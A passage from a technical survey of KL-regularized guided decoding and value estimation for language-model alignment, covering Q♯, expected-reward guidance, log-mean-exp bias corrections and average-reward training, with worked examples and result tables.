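Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, prove that this rule is optimal for an objective that covers one token at a time. The proof applies to a decoder that steers the next token and then leaves the rest of the response to the reference policy. In practice, decoders keep steering later tokens, so the average reward of unsteered completions underestimates the reward achievable after a given token. Mudgal and colleagues acknowledge that their objective is more restrictive than the usual whole-response objective. Han, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Value Augmented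 Sampling for Language Model Alignment and Personalization*, present the same rule as the solution to the whole-response problem, but the rule does not solve that problem in general.

Suppose, for example, that the reference policy is equally likely to write token A or token B next, and that its completions are correct 10% of the time after A and 50% of the time after B. At $\beta = 0.2$, the exact weights are $1 + 0.1 \times 147.4 = 15.7$ for A and $1 + 0.5 \times 147.4 = 74.7$ for B, so B should have probability $74.7/90.4 = 0.83$. The expected-reward rule makes B $e^{0.4/0.2} = 7.4$ times as likely as A, which gives B probability $7.4/8.4 = 0.88$.

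| β | Probability of B, exact rule | Probability of B, expected-reward rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| 0.2 | 0.83 | 0.88 |
| 0.05 | 0.83 | 0.9997 |

For small $\beta$, the tilted distribution is the reference policy conditioned on a correct answer. Five sixths of the reference policy's correct answers come after B, so the exact probability of B levels off at 0.833. Under the expected-reward rule, the odds are $e^{0.4/\beta}$, which grow without limit as $\beta$ shrinks.

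This does little harm at a single token. Always choosing B and then continuing optimally falls short of the optimal value by 0.18 nats, or 0.009 in reward units at $\beta = 0.05$. But a long response has many positions where candidates differ in success rate, and the unnecessary divergence adds up.

With a 0/1 reward, both rules rank tokens in the same order, because $Z(sa)$ increases with the success rate. Other rewards can reverse the order. In a counterexample from Zhou and colleagues, one branch always earns 0.1, while the other earns 1 with probability 0.05 and otherwise nothing, for an average of 0.05. As $\beta$ approaches 0, the expected-reward rule almost always chooses the safe branch and earns 0.1, while the exact rule almost always chooses the risky branch and then the continuation that earns 1. If the branches start out equally likely, the exact rule at $\beta = 0.2$ gives the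 risky one a probability of 0.84, compared with 0.44 under the expected-reward rule.

Zhou and colleagues also use the example to argue that the expected-reward rule can have a higher KL divergence than the exact rule. However, they count only the choice of branch in the exact rule's divergence. Reaching the reward of 1 within the risky branch adds another $\ln 20 = 3.0$ nats, so their conclusion holds only if the safe branch is less than a twentieth as likely as the risky one under the reference policy.

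Expected-reward guidance has still worked well in practice. Han and colleagues used it to improve summaries. GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred the results to the best of 128 ordinary samples 49.1% of the time, and the guided method used less than a sixth of the computation. The average reward is also easier to estimate than $V^*$ because it depends less on rare successes. *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (2026) still scores the top candidate tokens by expected future reward.

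### How Q♯ learns the values

Q♯ trains a network to predict the distribution of final rewards that the reference policy would earn after a given prefix and token. The decoder then computes the log-mean-exp from the predicted distribution. For general rewards, the network outputs a histogram. For a 0/1 reward, the success rate determines the distribution, so the network outputs only the predicted rate $\hat p(sa)$ and trains with binary cross-entropy loss. The prediction does not depend on the KL coefficient $\beta$, so the same network works for any value of $\beta$.

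When rewards are 0 or 1, the average reward is the success rate. A developer who already has a network for expected-reward guidance can therefore switch to the exact rule by changing the decoding formula from $e^{\hat p/\beta}$ to $1 + \hat p\,(e^{1/\beta} - 1)$.

The training data come from repeated rounds of the following steps:

1. Pick a random position $t$ in the response.
2. Let the current guided decoder write the tokens before $t$.
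3. Let the reference policy write the rest, and score the finished response.
4. Store the final reward with every prefix from position $t$ onward.

The guided decoder generates the opening because it will produce texts that the reference policy rarely generates, and a network trained only on reference responses might predict badly on those texts. The reference policy must finish the response because the value is defined by the reference policy's completions. Prefixes that end before $t$ are unsuitable because the guided decoder generated part of what follows them, which would make the success rate look too high.

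Zhou and colleagues collected 16 responses to each training question, using only the reference policy in the first round. They discarded questions whose responses were all correct or all wrong, and stopped after two rounds because accuracy no longer improved.

The filter raises the apparent success rate on hard questions. If the true rate is 2%, only 28% of such questions have at least one correct response out of 16, and those questions average 7.2% correct responses. Part of this error is harmless, because it raises the predictions for all candidate tokens on the same question.

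The network is a version of Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters. It takes a prefix and one candidate token and outputs one value, so scoring the whole vocabulary would take more than 100,000 evaluations at every position. Zhou and colleagues score only the reference policy's top 20 tokens, and they do this in a single pass by preventing the candidates from influencing one another. They found that this performed similarly to scoring every token.

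### The error bound for Q♯

The main theorem bounds the total amount by which the guided policies $\pi_1, \dots, \pi_K$ fall short of the optimum over $K$ rounds. For rewards between 0 and 1, it has the form

$$\sum_{k=1}^K \big(J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_k)\big) \;\lesssim\; A\left(\sqrt{B \sum_{t,k} \mathrm{CV}_{t,k}^2} \;+\; B \max_t E_t\right).$$

Here $A$ is the vocabulary size, $\delta$ is the probability that the bound fails, and $B$ is $\ln(1/\delta)$ plus the network's total regret in predicting rewards. For each prefix, the coefficient of variation of $e^{r/\beta}$ is its standard deviation over reference completions divided by its mean, and $\mathrm{CV}_{t,k}$ averages this ratio over the prefixes reached in round $k$. The squared ratio for a given prefix is the same chi-squared divergence that sets the sampling error of $\hat V$, but between optimal and reference completions of that prefix.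 $E_t$ is the largest value of $e^{(1 - V^*)/\beta}$ at position $t$.

The variability that makes $\hat V$ hard to sample therefore also makes the values hard to learn. If completions of each prefix nearly always have the same reward, the square-root term disappears and the bound grows only with $B$, which can be logarithmic in $K$ or smaller. The theorem assumes that the network can represent the true reward distributions. The factor $A$ comes from a modified algorithm that samples one token uniformly at random at the switch, and this factor makes the bound very loose for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens.

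For 0/1 rewards, Zhou and colleagues remove $\beta$ from the bound by replacing $\mathrm{CV}^2$ with $(1-p)/p$ and $E_t$ with the largest value of $1/p$. They conclude that it suffices for the reference policy to have a reasonable chance of solving the problem. However, the maximum is over all prefixes, including responses that have already ended in a wrong answer. These have $p = 0$, so the simplified bound is infinite. The bound in the general theorem stays finite because $E_t$ is at most $e^{1/\beta}$, but $e^{1/\beta}$ is about 22,000 at the $\beta = 0.1$ used in their experiments. The theory therefore supports the method in the limit of many rounds but gives little indication of how much data a real model needs.

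### Experiments with Q♯

Zhou and colleagues compared Q♯ with expected-reward guidance at $\beta = 0.1$ on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and on MATH500. Each accuracy below is for one sampled response per problem, and KL is the divergence from the reference policy, in nats.

| Reference policy and test | Accuracy, no guidance | Accuracy, expected reward | Accuracy, Q♯ | KL, expected reward | KL, Q♯ |
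|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, GSM8K | 69.1 | 77.8 | 78.4 | 6.39 | 2.65 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 82.9 | 84.5 | 85.1 | 7.43 | 3.67 |
| Llama 3 8B, MATH500 | 25.4 | 24.9 | 27.1 | 15.27 | 7.14 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH500 | 43.9 | 45.3 | 46.7 | 26.8 | 8.69 |

The difference in KL is large and consistent, as the two-token example predicts, because with 0/1 rewards the expected-reward rule prefers the same tokens too strongly. The accuracy advantage of 0.6 to 2.2 points is less certain because each score has a standard error of about one point on GSM8K and two on MATH500, although Q♯ was ahead in all four comparisons. When Zhou and colleagues varied $\beta$ on GSM8K validation problems, Q♯ was more accurate at a given KL, and expected-reward guidance did worse than no guidance once it was strong enough.

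The 1B network could also guide much larger models. On MATH500, it raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 70B from 60.6% to 63.1%, and a 3B network raised it to 64.1%. With Llama 3 70B, the gains were only 0.8 and 1.1 points.

The result was clearer on an artificial planning task, in which the model had to find a path from the center of a star-shaped graph to a goal. Ordinary training had taught it to pick the first step at random. Q♯ and expected-reward guidance both brought accuracy close to 100%, while the policy-training methods REINFORCE, DPO and RPO did not fix the problem. The similar accuracy of the two guidance methods is again consistent with a 0/1 reward, under which both rate the same token as best.

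The network sometimes gives better results when it ranks complete responses than when it guides decoding. Zhou and colleagues also used it to score eight complete responses from the unguided model and kept the highest-scoring one. With Llama 3 8B on GSM8K, this gave 85.9%, compared with 78.4% for a single guided response. With Llama 3.1 8B on MATH500, it gave 54.0%, compared with 46.7%. This method requires generating about eight times as much text.

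### Which errors change the choice of token

An error that multiplies every candidate's $\hat Z(sa)$ by the same factor has no effect on guided decoding, however large the factor, because normalization removes it. Normalization also removes useful information that all candidates share. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* gives an example in which the estimated value is always one token out of date. The estimate is correct for the text so far but is the same for every possible next token, so the guided decoder behaves exactly like the reference policy.

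Estimation errors matter when they differ between candidates. The most obvious case is when all of a candidate's rollouts fail, which gives it $\hat Z = 1$ whatever its true success rate. In the two-token example with eight rollouts per token, this happens to A 43% of the time. At $\beta = 0.05$, a single successful rollout from B then reduces A's probability to practically zero, when it should be 0.17.

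In other draws A has one or two successes and gets too much weight. If a decoder uses new rollouts for each choice, its overall probability of picking a token is the average of that token's estimated probability over all possible draws. For B this average is 0.844, close to the exact 0.833. Random errors in new rollouts therefore largely average out over repeated responses, though they may have changed which token was picked in any single response.

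These errors do not average out on hard prompts. Suppose the success rates are 0.01 and 0.05 instead. The exact probability of B is still 0.833, but the average probability with eight rollouts per token is only 0.63. In 61% of draws, no rollout succeeds after either token and the decoder falls back on the reference probabilities, so guidance is weakest on prompts where the reference policy rarely succeeds.

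Ji, Tutunov and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Power Sampling*, analyze the error that normalization introduces. Each $\hat Z(sa)$ is unbiased, but a ratio of unbiased estimates is generally biased, and they prove that the bias in the token probabilities shrinks as $1/N$ for $N$ rollouts per candidate. Their decoder uses no external reward and samples responses in proportion to the fourth power of their reference probability, which is the tilted distribution for a reward of $\ln \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ and $\beta = 1/3$. They use eight candidates with eight rollouts each, and correct the bias with a jackknife, which combines the full estimate with versions that each omit one rollout. Without the correction, accuracy fell by 4.29% on average over three models and three benchmarks, so the bias matters at eight rollouts.

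A trained network has a different weakness. It makes the same error every time it evaluates a given prefix, so repeated sampling does not average the error out. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* shows how small errors like this build up. In its example, each token is equally likely to be a, b or c under the reference policy, and a response is acceptable if it contains no c. The estimated value is exact except that it is too high by a factor of $1 + \varepsilon$ after every a. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the decoder writes a 52.4% of the time instead of 50%. The divergence from $\pi^*$ is 0.45 nats over 400 tokens and 11 nats over 10,000 tokens. Every response is still acceptable, so the reward does not fall in this example, but other patterns of error could reduce it.

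Errors do not build up in this way if $\hat Z(s)$ always equals the average of $\hat Z(sa)$ over the reference policy's next tokens $a$. The estimates are then the exact values for some slightly different reward. When the decoder's token probabilities are multiplied together, the intermediate values cancel, leaving only the errors at the start and end of the response. A trained network may not satisfy this condition, so the paper lets the decoder sometimes delete tokens, with probabilities chosen so that finished responses follow $\pi^*$ even if the intermediate values are wrong.

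The formula for turning a predicted success rate into a weight also affects which prediction errors change the weight most. At $\beta = 0.05$, raising a prediction by 0.02 multiplies the expected-reward weight by 1.49 at any success rate. The same error changes the exact weight by 4% if the true rate is 0.5, but doubles it if the true rate is 0.02. A network for the exact rule therefore needs good relative accuracy at low success rates. This is one argument for cross-entropy, which penalizes such errors more heavily than squared error does. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, cross-entropy was better by 0.9 points on GSM8K and 2.0 on MATH, but these differences could be noise because each validation set had about 750 problems.

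### Decoders that sample values for reasoning

Several decoders from 2026 estimate the values by sampling during generation instead of training a network. *ETS* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies the exact weights to blocks of text. At each of a few guidance steps, the reference policy generates $M$ candidate blocks and completes each one $K$ times. The decoder averages $e^{r/\beta}$ over each block's completions and picks one block with probability proportional to its average. The reference probabilities do not appear in the weights because the candidates are already samples from the reference policy.

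Li and colleagues recommend $K = 3$ and four or eight guidance steps. With four steps and, say, eight candidates, the decoder generates about 44 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. Much of this runs in parallel, and the measured slowdown was about sevenfold.

| Method, Qwen3-8B | Mean accuracy on four benchmarks | Time relative to one response |
|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 60.57 | 1 |
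| Best of N | 66.31 | 5.16 |
| ETS | 69.34 | 7.35 |
| ETS, smaller model writes the completions | 66.45 | 5.26 |
| Model trained with GRPO | 65.98 | 1 |

Three completions are too few to estimate a value accurately. A block with a success rate of 0.1 has no correct completion among three 73% of the time. Li and colleagues nevertheless found that adding candidates helped more than adding completions. Because each average is unbiased, the chosen block's distribution approaches the exact one as the number of candidates $M$ grows, even with $K = 1$ completion each, so many candidates with rough values can replace a few with precise ones. The error bound that Li and colleagues give, of order $I/\sqrt M + I\varepsilon$ for $I$ steps and a maximum error $\varepsilon$ in the averages, is therefore pessimistic in suggesting that many candidates and accurate averages are both necessary.

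The reward in ETS is also only a stand-in for correctness. The decoder has no answer key, so a completion earns 1 if its final answer matches the majority and 0 otherwise. A wrong answer that most completions share therefore earns 1. Li and colleagues' table omits plain majority voting, so it doesn't show how much the guidance adds to the vote. Ji and colleagues included this baseline on MATH500, where voting over 16 responses scored 67.0% with Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 70.8% for their decoder. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, voting scored higher than the decoder, 78.9% to 75.8%.

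Markovic-Voronov, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling for Quality*, save computation by sampling future values only where they expect this to help. Their decoder uses sequential Monte Carlo, which extends many partial responses in parallel and periodically replaces weak ones with copies of promising ones. Ordinary steps use only the rewards so far. When copying produces duplicates with low rewards, the decoder proposes a new ending for each and compares short rollouts from the old and new versions to decide whether to accept the new ending. With Qwen2.5-7B, the method reached 78.4% on MATH500 and 87.8% on the programming benchmark HumanEval. These results do not isolate the rollouts' contribution, because the decoder also uses rewards for partial responses and sharpens the reference distribution.

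Two other methods use the same target with other substitutes for full rollouts. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) combines sequential Monte Carlo with a trained value function to steer agents whose weights are not accessible. *Multiple Importance Sampling for Guided Speculative Inference* (2026) draws $N$ candidates for the next reasoning step and picks one with probability proportional to the exponential of its reward. This needs no rollouts, but the quality of the result is limited by how well the reward model scores unfinished solutions.

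## Reducing the bias or replacing the estimate

Several corrections reduce the bias of $\hat V$ using information from the same responses used to compute it. They work when a sample contains a mixture of rewards, but do nothing when it contains no correct answer, which is where the largest errors occur. Outside information about the success rate can help in that case. Some training methods avoid the log-mean-exp altogether.

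### Adding back the second-order term

For large $N$ the bias is about $-\beta\,\mathrm{Var}(W)/(2NZ^2)$, where $W = e^{r/\beta}$ is the weight of one response. The simplest correction estimates this quantity from the sample and adds it back:

$$\hat V_{\text{corr}} = \hat V + \frac{\beta\, s_W^2}{2N \hat Z^2},$$

where $s_W^2$ is the sample variance of the weights, with the usual divisor $N-1$. With two correct responses out of eight and $\beta = 0.5$, the correction is 0.041 and the estimate rises from 0.477 to 0.518.

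If all eight responses are wrong, every weight is 1, so $s_W^2 = 0$ and the correction leaves the estimate at zero. For the prompt with $p = 0.1$, this happens in 43% of samples.

The correction therefore raises only the estimates from samples with at least one correct answer. On this prompt, those estimates were already too high, averaging 0.364 when $V^*$ is 0.247. The correction brings the overall mean closer to $V^*$ by raising their average further, to 0.409.

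### The jackknife

The jackknife removes the leading term of the bias without a formula for it. If the bias is roughly $c/N$ for some constant $c$, then estimates from $N$ and from $N-1$ responses have slightly different biases, and a weighted difference cancels them:

$$\hat V_J = N \hat V - (N-1)\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N \hat V_{-i},$$

where $\hat V_{-i}$ is the estimate with response $i$ left out. The leading bias is $N \cdot c/N - (N-1)\cdot c/(N-1) = 0$. Nowozin developed a family of such estimators, in which order $m$ leaves out up to $m$ responses at a time and reduces the bias to order $N^{-(m+1)}$.

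Exact binomial calculations for $p = 0.1$ and $N = 8$ show the effect of each correction. The error columns give the root-mean-square error of a single estimate, which combines bias and random error.

| Estimate | Bias, β = 0.5 | Error, β = 0.5 | Bias, β = 0.2 | Error, β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-mean-exp | −0.040 | 0.201 | −0.185 | 0.372 |
| With second-order term | −0.014 | 0.217 | −0.144 | 0.384 |
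| First-order jackknife | −0.006 | 0.222 | −0.037 | 0.452 |

Both corrections reduce the bias but increase the error of a single estimate. This makes them useful for an average over many prompts, where random errors cancel, and a poor choice for a regression target that training reuses for one prompt.

The jackknife also behaves oddly at small $\beta$. At $\beta = 0.2$, one correct response out of eight gives an estimate of 0.957, but two give only 0.779. At $\beta = 0.1$, one correct response gives 1.40, although the maximum reward is 1. With no correct responses, every leave-one-out estimate is zero, so the jackknife estimate is also zero. The jackknife has to offset these zeros with higher estimates in other samples, mostly those with a single success.

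Higher orders amplify noise further. With eight responses, the second-order version is 32 times the full estimate, minus 49 times the average leave-one-out estimate, plus 18 times the average leave-two-out estimate. *Doubly Reparameterized Gradient Estimators for Monte Carlo Objectives* (2018) notes that the expected estimate is also no longer guaranteed to lie below the true value.

Extra responses can reduce the added variance. *U-Statistics for Importance-Weighted Variational Inference* (2023) fixes the subset size, which determines the bias, and averages the estimates from all subsets of that size in a larger sample. One of its experiments uses 24 samples and subsets of eight and seven. For the prompt above at $\beta = 0.5$, combining those subset sizes would keep the jackknife's bias of −0.006, while the plain estimate from all 24 responses would have a bias of about −0.014.

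### Unbiased estimates from a random number of samples

With 0/1 rewards, no estimator based on a fixed number of responses is unbiased for $V^*$ at every success rate $p$. The expectation of any such estimator is a weighted sum of binomial probabilities, which is a polynomial in $p$. $V^*$ is the logarithm of a linear function of $p$, which is not a polynomial.

A random number of responses gets around this. Luo, Beatson and colleagues (2020), in *SUMO*, start from the fact that the expected estimate converges to the true value as samples are added. The true value is therefore the expected one-sample estimate plus the sum of all later expected increases. Their estimator draws a random stopping point $K$, computes the increases up to it, and divides each by the probability of getting that far:

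$$\hat V_{\text{SUMO}} = \hat V_1 + \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{\hat V_{k+1} - \hat V_k}{\Pr(K \ge k)}.$$

Later increases appear less often but count for more when they do, so the expectation is exactly $V^*$.

The drawback is higher variance. Luo and colleagues show that the mean square of the $k$-th increase shrinks like $1/k^2$. Finite variance is then guaranteed only if $\Pr(K \ge k)$ falls more slowly than $1/k$, which makes the expected number of samples infinite. As a compromise, they set $\Pr(K \ge k) = 1/k$ up to $k = 80$ and let it decline geometrically after that. This uses about five terms on average but doesn't guarantee finite variance.

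Suppose that, with $\beta = 0.5$, the first 20 responses are wrong, the 21st is correct, and the draw stops there. The last increase is 0.133, and the estimator multiplies it by 20 to give 2.66. Most other draws on a hard prompt give zero. The estimates average to the right value, but few are usable as targets.

Luo and colleagues tested the estimator on generative models of images, where lower test scores are better. With an average of 50 terms on the MNIST digits, the plain bound gave 84.50, the jackknife 84.75 and SUMO 84.40. On OMNIGLOT, a set of handwritten characters, the scores were 103.99, 104.08 and 103.79. SUMO's gains were small, and the jackknife did worse than the plain bound. SUMO helped much more when training had to *minimize* the log-probability, because a model can then lower a plain estimate by increasing its bias. A\*-PO does not have this problem, since its reference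 policy is frozen.

*Efficient Debiased Evidence Estimation by Multilevel Monte Carlo Sampling* (Ishikawa and Goda, 2020) reduces the computation needed to remove the bias. A common form of multilevel sampling compares the estimate from $2n$ responses with the average of the estimates from its two halves. The linear part of the error is the same in both and cancels. For bounded rewards, the mean square of the remaining difference shrinks as $1/n^2$, fast enough for both the variance and the expected computation to be finite. The difference is still zero when all eight sampled responses are wrong.

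### Putting a prior on the success rate

With 0/1 rewards, $V^*$ depends only on $p$, so one can estimate $p$ first, using a prior, and insert the result into the formula. A Beta$(a, b)$ prior acts like $a$ earlier successes and $b$ earlier failures. After $k$ correct responses out of $N$, the estimated success rate is

$$\tilde p = \frac{a + k}{a + b + N}, \qquad \tilde V = \beta \ln\left(1 + \tilde p\,(e^{1/\beta} - 1)\right).$$

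After eight wrong answers, the prior has a large effect:

| Prior | Estimated $p$ | Value, β = 0.5 | Value, β = 0.2 | Value, β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Beta(0.1, 0.9) | 0.011 | 0.034 | 0.194 | 0.955 |
| Beta(0.5, 0.5) | 0.056 | 0.152 | 0.444 | 0.971 |
| Beta(1, 1), uniform | 0.100 | 0.247 | 0.551 | 0.977 |

When all eight responses are wrong, the uniform prior gives an estimate of 0.551 at $\beta = 0.2$, which happens to be the true value for the prompt with $p = 0.1$. For a prompt with $p = 0.01$, all eight responses are wrong 92% of the time, and the true value is only 0.181.

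At $\beta = 0.01$, the choice among these three priors hardly matters, because any success rate that is not astronomically small gives a value near 1. The value depends mainly on whether the prompt is solvable at all. If a developer assigns a 50% probability to the reference policy never being able to solve a prompt, and otherwise assumes a uniform prior on the success rate, then after eight failures the probability that the prompt is unsolvable is 90% and the estimated success rate is 0.01. Inserting 0.01 into the formula gives 0.954. Averaging $V^*$ over the possible success rates gives 0.097, because the value is zero with 90% probability.

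The first calculation averages $Z$ and then takes the logarithm, while the second averages $\log Z$. The second is the right one for a regression target judged by squared error, because the posterior mean of $V^*$ minimizes the expected squared error. However, the second calculation is also very sensitive to the assumed share of unsolvable prompts.

It is reasonable to fit the prior to the counts from the whole training set, so that a dataset with many failures lowers the estimate for each failed prompt. A method called MoPPS already keeps a Bayesian accuracy estimate for each prompt, but uses it to select prompts of medium difficulty for training.

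### Sampling hundreds of responses

In *Soft Policy Optimization*, Cohen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reduce the need for a prior by drawing 800 reference responses per prompt before training. They insert the success rate of these responses into the formula. For 7,500 prompts, this would take six million responses, a hundred times as many as A\*-PO uses.

Their coefficient is $\beta = 1/\ln 100{,}000 \approx 0.087$, so a correct answer gets 100,000 times the weight of a wrong one. Even 800 samples can then be too few. If a prompt's success probability is $p = 0.001$, there is a 45% chance that all 800 attempts fail. With rewards of 0 and 1, the estimate would then be zero, although the true value is 0.40. A uniform prior on $p$ would give an estimate of 0.42 after the same 800 failures.

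Cohen and colleagues also describe a way to avoid the logarithm's bias when a model *learns* values from sampled estimates. They score correct answers 0 and wrong ones −1, so every weight $w = e^{r/\beta}$ lies between 0 and 1 and can serve as a probability in a cross-entropy loss. If the model predicts value $v$, the loss is

$$-w\,\frac{v}{\beta} - (1-w)\ln\left(1 - e^{v/\beta}\right).$$

This loss is linear in $w$, so replacing the exact average weight with a noisy but unbiased estimate leaves the expected loss unchanged, with its minimum at $e^{v/\beta} = \mathbb{E}[w]$. Training on it effectively averages the weights before taking the logarithm, as Q♯ does by predicting a success rate. A squared loss on $\ln \hat w$ would instead train the model toward the average of $\ln \hat w$, which is biased.

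They applied this idea to partial responses, running 10 completions at each token where the success rate changed sharply. Adding 50,000 responses labeled this way improved results on programming problems. Adding the same completions as ordinary training data did not, so the value labels themselves helped. The value of the whole prompt still comes from the 800-sample estimate, and they did not test smaller samples.

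### Using the average reward

Moonshot AI trained its language models Kimi K1.5 and K2 with a simpler method, which keeps the squared loss but replaces $V^*$ with the average reward $\bar r$ of the policy that generated the responses. That policy also serves as the reference. The average is never above $V^*$, and the gap grows as $\beta$ falls.

*Approximation of Log-Partition Function in Policy Mirror Descent Induces Implicit Regularization* works out which policy this loss leads to, given unlimited data. Policy mirror descent is the general name for solving a sequence of KL-regularized problems, each with the latest policy as its reference. An earlier section gave the condition that the ratio $\rho = \pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ satisfies when the value in the target is wrong. With $\hat V = \bar r$, it reads

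$$\ln \rho(y) + \tau \rho(y) = \frac{r(x,y) - \bar r}{\beta},$$

where $\tau \ge 0$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. The solution is

$$\rho(y) = \exp\left(\frac{r - \bar r}{\beta} - \mathcal{W}\!\left(\tau e^{(r - \bar r)/\beta}\right)\right),$$

in which $\mathcal{W}$ is the Lambert function, the inverse of $w \mapsto w e^w$.

The same policy is the exact optimum of a different problem, one with a second penalty:

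$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) - \frac{c}{2}\,\chi^2(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The condition above comes from setting the derivative of the objective with respect to each response's probability to zero, with a multiplier for the requirement that probabilities sum to 1. This gives $r - \beta \ln\rho - c\rho = \text{constant}$, and dividing by $\beta$ gives the condition, with $c = \beta\tau$. The extra chi-squared penalty discourages large probability ratios much more strongly than the KL penalty does.

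Any value below $V^*$, not just the average reward, makes $\tau$ positive and so adds a chi-squared penalty. This gives a more precise meaning to Sakhi and colleagues' view that an underestimate is a form of caution.

For 0/1 rewards, the paper shows that $c$ approaches $p(1-p)$ as $\beta$ goes to zero. The implicit penalty therefore remains when the explicit one has almost vanished. Solving the condition numerically gives these success rates after one round:

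| β | Exact value, $p = 0.1$ | Average reward, $p = 0.1$ | Exact value, $p = 0.01$ | Average reward, $p = 0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.451 | 0.345 | 0.069 | 0.060 |
| 0.2 | 0.943 | 0.568 | 0.600 | 0.160 |
| 0.05 | 1.000 | 0.900 | 1.000 | 0.379 |

The average reward is the slower method with perfect information, especially on hard prompts, but it is easier to estimate from few samples. With eight responses to the prompt with $p = 0.1$, the average reward has a standard deviation of 0.106, compared with 0.323 for $\hat V$ at $\beta = 0.2$. According to the paper's error bounds, the average reward gives a smaller target error than the log-mean-exp when the sample size is below about $1/p$.

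Its experiments used Qwen2.5-7B and a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, both trained on about 17,000 mathematics problems with 16 responses per prompt and 16 updates per round of generation. Scores are averages over AIME 2024 and 2025.

| Method | 7B | 30B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 13.80 | 32.24 |
| GSPO, a variant of GRPO | 13.75 | 43.96 |
| On-policy gradient | 18.49 | – |
| Average reward, best coefficient | 19.58 | 44.01 |

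The average-reward method clearly beat GRPO, but only tied with GSPO on the larger model. On the 7B model it scored 19.58, 17.55 and 19.58 at coefficients of 0.005, 0.01 and 0.02. The dip at 0.01 suggests differences of two points may be noise, so the method's lead over the on-policy method is uncertain. It trained about 4.5 times faster per token than the on-policy method, because generating large batches is more efficient.

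The paper also tests the same loss with a log-mean-exp in place of the average, using a leave-one-out estimate for both. It reports this comparison as training curves, without a table of scores. The log-mean-exp version was highly unstable and could collapse, even with a much larger $\beta$.

The size of the targets helps explain why. Right answers earned 1 and wrong ones −1 in these runs. With $\beta = 0.01$ and one correct response in a group of 16, the target for the correct response is an increase of 200 nats in both versions. The target for each of the 15 wrong responses is a decrease of 197 nats in the log-mean-exp version and 13 in the average-reward version.

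In Brantley and colleagues' sweep for A\*-PO, by contrast, accuracy improved as they moved away from the plain average. But A\*-PO trains on nearly fresh responses, and they never set the estimation coefficient below 1/8. The unstable runs used stale responses and a very small coefficient in both the estimate and the loss. OAPL also trains on stale responses, but it was stable with an estimation coefficient of 1.

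### Learning the value during training

Another option is to let the training loss determine the value. Treat $V$ as an unknown in the squared loss,

$$\ell(\pi, V) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\left[\left(\beta\ln\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} - r(x,y) + V(x)\right)^2\right],$$

where $q$ is the distribution of the training responses. For a given policy, the best $V$ is the average of $r - \beta\ln(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. If $\pi = \pi^*$, this quantity equals $V^*$ for every response. If the policy has not yet moved from the reference, it is just the average reward of the data. A learned value therefore starts at the average reward and reaches $V^*$ only when the policy reaches $\pi^*$.

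DRO trains a second network to predict $V(x)$ together with the policy. Because the network shares information between prompts, one response per prompt is enough, which suits fixed datasets of scored responses. The drawbacks are the extra memory and computation, and any errors the network makes on unfamiliar prompts. According to Ritter and colleagues, the training of Starling-7B used a cruder method that assumes a single constant for all prompts. At $\beta = 0.5$, the true values for prompts with success rates of 0.1 and 0.9 are 0.247 and 0.955, so one constant cannot fit both.

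Generative flow networks, or GFlowNets, train a model to produce objects with probabilities proportional to given weights, which here are $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}$. Their trajectory balance loss is $\ell(\pi, V)$ divided by $\beta^2$, with a network predicting $\ln Z$.

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Normalization*, use the learned $Z$ as a measure of difficulty. For the true partition function and 0/1 rewards, inverting the formula for $Z$ recovers the success rate exactly:

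$$p = \frac{Z - 1}{e^{1/\beta} - 1}.$$

Kim and colleagues derive a different relation, because their $Z_\phi$ is the one that minimizes the loss at the current policy $\pi_\theta$:

$$p = \beta\ln Z_\phi - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{old}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta).$$

Here $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is both the reference policy and the policy that generated the latest responses. It is replaced at every step, so the KL term stays small, below 0.004 in the paper's measurements after multiplying by $\beta$. The paper drops this term and uses $p \approx \beta\ln Z_\phi$.

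The two relations are not interchangeable. With a success rate of $p = 0.1$ and the paper's coefficient of $\beta = 0.05$, the true optimal value $\beta\ln Z$ is 0.885, but the learned $\beta\ln Z_\phi$ is about 0.1. Putting the learned $Z_\phi$ into the exact inversion would give a success rate of about one in 80 million. In this setting the learned partition function is in effect a prediction of the average reward, so the method is closer to Kimi's than its name suggests.

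The prediction takes little compute because a small network makes it from stored prompt embeddings. Its correlation with observed accuracy stayed above 0.5 after about 20 steps. Given two similar-looking versions of a problem, the network identified the harder one 65% to 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Kim and colleagues train on prompts with a predicted success rate near 0.5 and reuse correct responses from prompts whose prediction was poor. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, their method averaged 40.1 on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 37.2 for GRPO and 36.5 for FlowRL, an earlier GFlowNet method with a learned $Z$.

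They also replaced FlowRL's network with an average over each prompt's responses. This version learned faster and reached higher accuracy than the original, but lower accuracy than their full method. They conclude that learning $Z$ is better than estimating it from a batch. However, the full method also selects prompts and reuses responses, and without those additions the batch average performed better. Neither version used a log-mean-exp.

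### Losses that remove the value

The batch average in that comparison leads to a loss with no value in it. Substituting the best $V$ into the squared loss leaves

$$\min_V \ell(\pi, V) = \mathrm{Var}_{y\sim q}\left[r(x,y) - \beta\ln\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

AGRO (Tang et al., 2025) minimizes the variance of the reward minus the scaled log-ratio across responses to the same prompt. This variance is zero when the difference is the same for every response, and the difference must then equal $V^*$, the only constant for which the probabilities sum to 1.

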